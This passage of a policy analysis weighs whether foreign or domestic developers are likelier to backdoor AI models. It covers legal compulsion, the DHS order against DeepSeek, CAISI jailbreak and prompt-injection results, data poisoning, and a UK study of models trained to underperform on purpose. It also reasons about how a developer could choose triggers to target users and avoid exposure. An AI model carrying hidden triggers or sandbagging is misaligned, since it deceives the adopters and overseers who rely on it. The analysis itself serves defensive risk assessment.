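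In a letter to the US Department of Commerce, the House China Select Committee cited reports that Chinese military hospitals, mobilisation planners and police use DeepSeek's models. If the reports are right, they show that the Chinese state values the models, but they are weak evidence about whether the models have been sabotaged. The Chinese army would also have to worry about a backdoor in weights it uses, unless the trigger was very narrow.

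### What a government can order

Most public debate about legal compulsion concerns access to data. An order to change a product is a bigger demand, and its legal basis is less clear in both countries.

| Law | What it can require | Limits and review | Use to change a product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support for intelligence work, and secrecy about it | Agencies must respect lawful rights, but no independent court approves requests | No publicly known case |
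| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Correction of illegal content, including by further training | Regulators enforce the rules on services for the Chinese public | The rules openly provide for it |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Help with collecting communications | A secret court oversees the surveillance, and companies can challenge orders there | Yahoo reportedly changed its email system |
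| US All Writs Act | Help with carrying out a court's order | Ordinary courts decide whether the burden is reasonable | The FBI tried to make Apple write software |
| US Defense Production Act | Priority for government contracts | Companies can sue | The Pentagon reportedly threatened Anthropic with it |

Article 7 of China's intelligence law requires, in very general terms, every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Lawyers have argued over whether this covers backdoors. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks, gave American regulators an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law did not allow the state to order manufacturers to plant them. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether anything can stop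 the government from making the demand anyway. Clarke's objection is more important for an adopter than the firm's opinion, because a legal limit offers little protection if a company cannot realistically enforce it in court.

China's generative AI rules, which impose censorship openly rather than by secret order, show that regulators treat training as something they can control. A provider that finds its service has produced illegal content must fix the problem, and the rules list further training as one way to do so.

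American law gives companies more chances to resist government demands, though often in secret. Yahoo challenged an order to hand over foreigners' communications in 2007, lost, and complied after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had later built software to search all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was broadly right, an American provider secretly altered a hosted service at its government's request, and adopters of a hosted model would fear something similar.

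In a public case in 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, a judge in New York rejected a similar request about another phone, and the FBI dropped the first case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far the government can compel such help. Even the FBI argued only for help with one phone in its possession, a much narrower demand than secretly training a backdoor into a model that many companies use.

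In February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's Claude model without the company's restrictions. Requiring a company to sell an existing model on different terms fits the Act more easily than requiring it to retrain the model. The government did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on either requirement.

No court is publicly known to have ruled that China's intelligence law or American surveillance law lets the government order a developer to alter a model's weights. A clearer difference between the two countries is that an American developer can fight its government in open court and sometimes win. This protects the Lyon company less than the Ohio one, because American surveillance law gives foreigners abroad weaker protection than it gives Americans. Allied governments also make demands of technology companies. In early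 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, according to press reports, and Apple then withdrew the encryption feature from British customers.

### Ability to target particular users

To target a group of users with a backdoor, a developer needs a trigger that is common in those users' work and rare elsewhere, which gives a foreign developer an advantage. If a Chinese developer used the standard heading of an American government form as a trigger, the backdoor would almost never activate in China. An American developer that used the same heading would risk exposing the backdoor to its own staff, customers and regulators.

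A hosted provider doesn't need a trigger to target a customer, because it knows which account sent each request. Domestic providers are often better placed to use this information, since they usually have more customers in the country and may hold those customers' contracts, billing details and documents. The developer of an open-weight model learns nothing from a copy that an adopter runs locally, so it has to guess in advance what will distinguish its targets.

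### The chance of exposure and its cost

A developer that weighed the matter coldly would plant a backdoor only if

$$B > p\,C$$

where $B$ is what it expects to gain, $p$ is the chance that somebody finds the backdoor and traces it to the developer, and $C$ is what the developer would then lose.

The chance that a backdoor is exposed depends more on how the developer distributes the model than on the developer's nationality. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it with methods that did not exist when the model came out, so the developer cannot destroy the evidence. If outsiders have a 10% chance each year of finding a backdoor in such a model, they have a 41% chance of finding it within five years. A provider that hosts the model itself, however, can use a backdoor and then remove it.

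Exposure would probably harm a domestic developer more than a foreign one. Both would lose customers, but the domestic developer's executives could also go to prison. A foreign government might protect or compensate a developer that had acted on its behalf. A ban can also leave a foreign developer with less to lose in that market. But a backdoor discovered in one Chinese model would damage trust in all of them, which gives the Chinese government a reason for restraint. It might still accept that damage to reach one very valuable target.

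### Legal recourse

Suppose a model inserts a weakness into the Ohio company's product and the company loses $1 million. If it had a paid contract with an American provider, it could sue in a US court, which could order the provider to hand over its training records and internal messages. These could be important evidence of intent, which isn't visible in the weights. The company might recover much less than it lost, though, because such contracts usually limit what the provider has to pay.

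A company that downloads a free model has much less legal protection, whoever made it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence. Both licences provide the software without a warranty and exclude most liability. A company that wanted to sue over a deliberate backdoor would have to rely on laws against fraud or hacking. American courts and prosecutors can enforce these laws far more easily against a developer in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou.

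The Lyon company can also complain to European regulators, because the EU's AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. A complaint probably works better against American developers with offices and revenue in Europe than against a developer whose only presence there is a model hosted on Hugging Face.

### Access to the weights

Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the most capable American models are mostly available only as hosted services. Comparing a Chinese model with an American one therefore often means comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one, and people can easily attribute to nationality a difference that comes from access. There are exceptions. Ai2, an American developer, publishes its weights, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a hosted service as well as releasing its models.

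### The American order against DeepSeek

The US government has issued a binding rule in response to worries about foreign developers. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on 24 July 2026, and the government published it on 20 October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter 26 June, but most accounts give 24 July.) Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

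Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the Act, a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first public order under the Act, in 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company.

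A US order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems. The order does not cover national security systems or systems that handle the most tightly controlled intelligence. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

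Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that federal contractors whose civilian contracts contain the relevant clauses must look for DeepSeek products in their work for the government, including work by subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days.

An agency can ask for an exception by giving a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describing other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides whether to grant it. Agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order being issued. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, though agencies presumably received the order in July. The secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov.

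Most of the grounds concern DeepSeek's online services. Only the last two rows of the table would clearly apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own machine. The claim about biased or harmful content comes from MeriTalk's account.

| Ground | What it concerns | Applies to weights run locally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where agencies have wide access to company infrastructure | Hosted service | No |
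| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user | Hosted service | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Hosted service and apps | No |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | App | No |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Models | Yes |
| The models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Models | Yes |

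The malware claim is the weakest part of the order. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, DHS cited research on vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, which are not evidence of what DeepSeek trained its models to do. "Malware" is also a poor description of a backdoor in weights, because weights cannot run by themselves. DHS may have had a hidden behaviour in mind, since the council also reviewed unpublished evidence, but the public order does not identify one.

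The order's scope is therefore wider than most of the reasons given for it. If an American company downloads DeepSeek's weights and builds a product that runs entirely on an agency's own machines, the product appears to fall under the order, even though no prompts would reach China. A practical argument for a rule this broad is that an agency may find it hard to check how every supplier runs its models, and can usually buy another model at little extra cost.

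CyberScoop also notes that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and data collection could apply to American models. For the Lyon and Pune companies, the concern about a foreign government's access to data could also apply to an American hosted service, although the legal protections would differ from those in China.

### Earlier bans

The order extended restrictions that began soon after R1's release. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed similar bans by mid-February. Congress then barred DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems, with exceptions for national security work and research, in a law summarised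 in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

Other governments acted for similar reasons. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025 because they feared information leaks. In a brief on the Czech government's ban, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) also lists bans on official use, or warnings against it, in Australia, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the early restrictions abroad to concern about how the app handled data.

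The number of government bans adds little evidence about hidden behaviours in the weights, because the governments were mostly reacting to the same facts about one online service.

### What government evaluations tested

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI tested their ability in areas such as programming and mathematics, how well they resisted attacks, and whether they repeated Chinese government positions. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

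CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, again for ability and censorship. It found that the model's answers were much more censored in Chinese than in English.

Neither evaluation tested for backdoors, so good or bad results could not show whether the models have secret triggers. The security results concern ordinary weaknesses. The censorship results do describe a conditional behaviour, since the models' answers change with the subject and the language, but testers expected this behaviour and knew how to look for it.

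The UK's AI Security Institute has studied hidden behaviour more directly. In an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues at the institute, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. The researchers had trained those models for the game, so the result is evidence about the limits of testing and not about any Chinese developer.

### The case for treating foreign models as riskier

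The argument for extra caution with a developer in a rival country is that the country's government may want to harm the adopter, may be able to compel the developer, and may shield the developer afterwards. The adopter would also struggle to obtain documents or damages. This argument does not depend on evidence of a backdoor in a particular model. Since tests cannot rule one out, an adopter has to rely partly on what it knows about the developer's incentives.

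In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other American agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had used billions of word fragments from American models to train their own, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. If true, this is some evidence that the companies break rules when they benefit from it. But copying a rival's product is very different from sabotaging a customer, and it has an obvious commercial motive.

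How much the argument matters depends on who adopts the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of rival foreign developers and 0.5% of domestic ones would plant a backdoor in a model. A defence ministry might have a 50% chance of being a target, and a bakery a 0.1% chance.

| Adopter | Chance of being a target of a foreign backdoor | Chance of being a target of a domestic backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
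| Defence ministry | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| Bakery | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The foreign model is four times as risky in both rows. The ministry should care about the difference, and would probably accept a somewhat worse model to avoid the extra risk. The bakery would do better to limit what its agent can access. A software supplier falls in between, because an attacker might use its product to reach the ministry.

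David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has argued that who runs the server may matter more than who made the model. He is right about data, and this applies to American services too, since a European company that uses one sends its prompts to a foreign provider. But running a Chinese model on a trusted server does not remove anything the developer trained into it.

Defenders of open-weight models also point out that anyone can inspect them, whereas an adopter has to take a closed domestic model on trust. This advantage is real but limited, because inspection cannot reliably find an unknown trigger. The adopter mainly gains a fixed copy that it can keep testing. A company that does this testing could well be safer with a foreign open-weight model than with a domestic hosted one, but a company that gives the model wide permissions without testing it gets little of that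 benefit.

### When a domestic label misleads

A domestic company's model may be built on a foreign one. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion weights developed with support from a Japanese government programme. Users noticed that the model's configuration file named the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. A Japanese adopter who chose Rakuten's model to avoid Chinese weights would have got a further-trained version of them.

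Other developers have been more open. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, put Qwen in the name of a version of its SEA-LION model for South-East Asian languages. In South Korea, Naver acknowledged that its entry in a government contest for national models used a Qwen component to process images. In the United States, a user found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software, and Cursor then confirmed that its coding model, Composer 2, had started from Kimi K2.5.

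None of this suggests that the models have backdoors. Starting from a good open-weight model is sensible, and further training can make the model much more useful. But that training may leave a backdoor in place, as training on clean text did in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues. The domestic company might not know about the backdoor, and its assurances about its own training would be true but would not cover the original model.

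An adopter should therefore ask which weights a model started from, as well as who sells it. The DeepSeek order accounts for this by covering third-party products. A label such as "sovereign AI" does not identify the starting weights, and even those don't give a model's full history. If the American allegations about copying are correct, Chinese models have been trained on text generated by American ones, and Phantom Transfer showed that a bias can pass between model families in this way.

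Domestic developers can also release a backdoored model unintentionally, because they collect text from the same public internet as everyone else, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Insiders could also plant one. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. Neither case involved a known backdoor, but they show that insiders can disrupt training and that a domestic developer's employees can work for foreign interests.

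### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used supply-chain law against Anthropic, a domestic developer. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

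The dispute raised two concerns about a developer's power over its model. One was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude after the Pentagon had started to rely on it. The other was that Anthropic's training had already made Claude refuse certain work. This second concern applies even if Anthropic has no later access to the model, because the refusals are in the weights.

Courts have ruled in opposite ways under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also thought the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was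 Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This designation rests on the same Act that DHS used against DeepSeek, but on a different section, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that training could restrict the Pentagon's operations even if Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the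 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority was right that a developer doesn't need later access to affect a customer. But Anthropic had announced the restrictions at issue and negotiated over them. A customer who knows about a refusal can plan around it or choose another supplier, as the Pentagon did. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Claude has a hidden behaviour. On the majority's reading, a published safety rule and a secret backdoor can both count as manipulation, so an adopter can't tell from the official label which of them the government found.

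On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

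The dispute should also interest the companies in Lyon and Pune because it shows how hard the US government may push a developer to change what its model will do, using contracts and exclusion instead of a direct order. Anthropic resisted in public, but another developer might quietly agree, and its foreign customers might never find out.

### Which risk dominates

In the table, "hosted" means the developer runs the model. If a domestic cloud company hosts a foreign developer's open weights, the adopter faces the data risks of a domestic service and the hidden-behaviour risks of foreign weights. The entries are for an adopter that a foreign government might plausibly want to target. For most other adopters, ordinary mistakes and weak security are the bigger danger in all four cells.

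| | Hosted by the developer | Open weights run by the adopter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Foreign developer** | Exposure of data. The provider and perhaps its government can read every prompt, and the adopter has little legal recourse. | A hidden behaviour in the weights. Prompts stay with the adopter, but tests cannot rule out a planted trigger. |
| **Domestic developer** | Undisclosed changes to the service. The provider can alter the model or single out a customer, and the adopter cannot inspect the weights. | Unknown origins. The developer may have started from foreign weights, or missed poisoned data or an insider's changes. |
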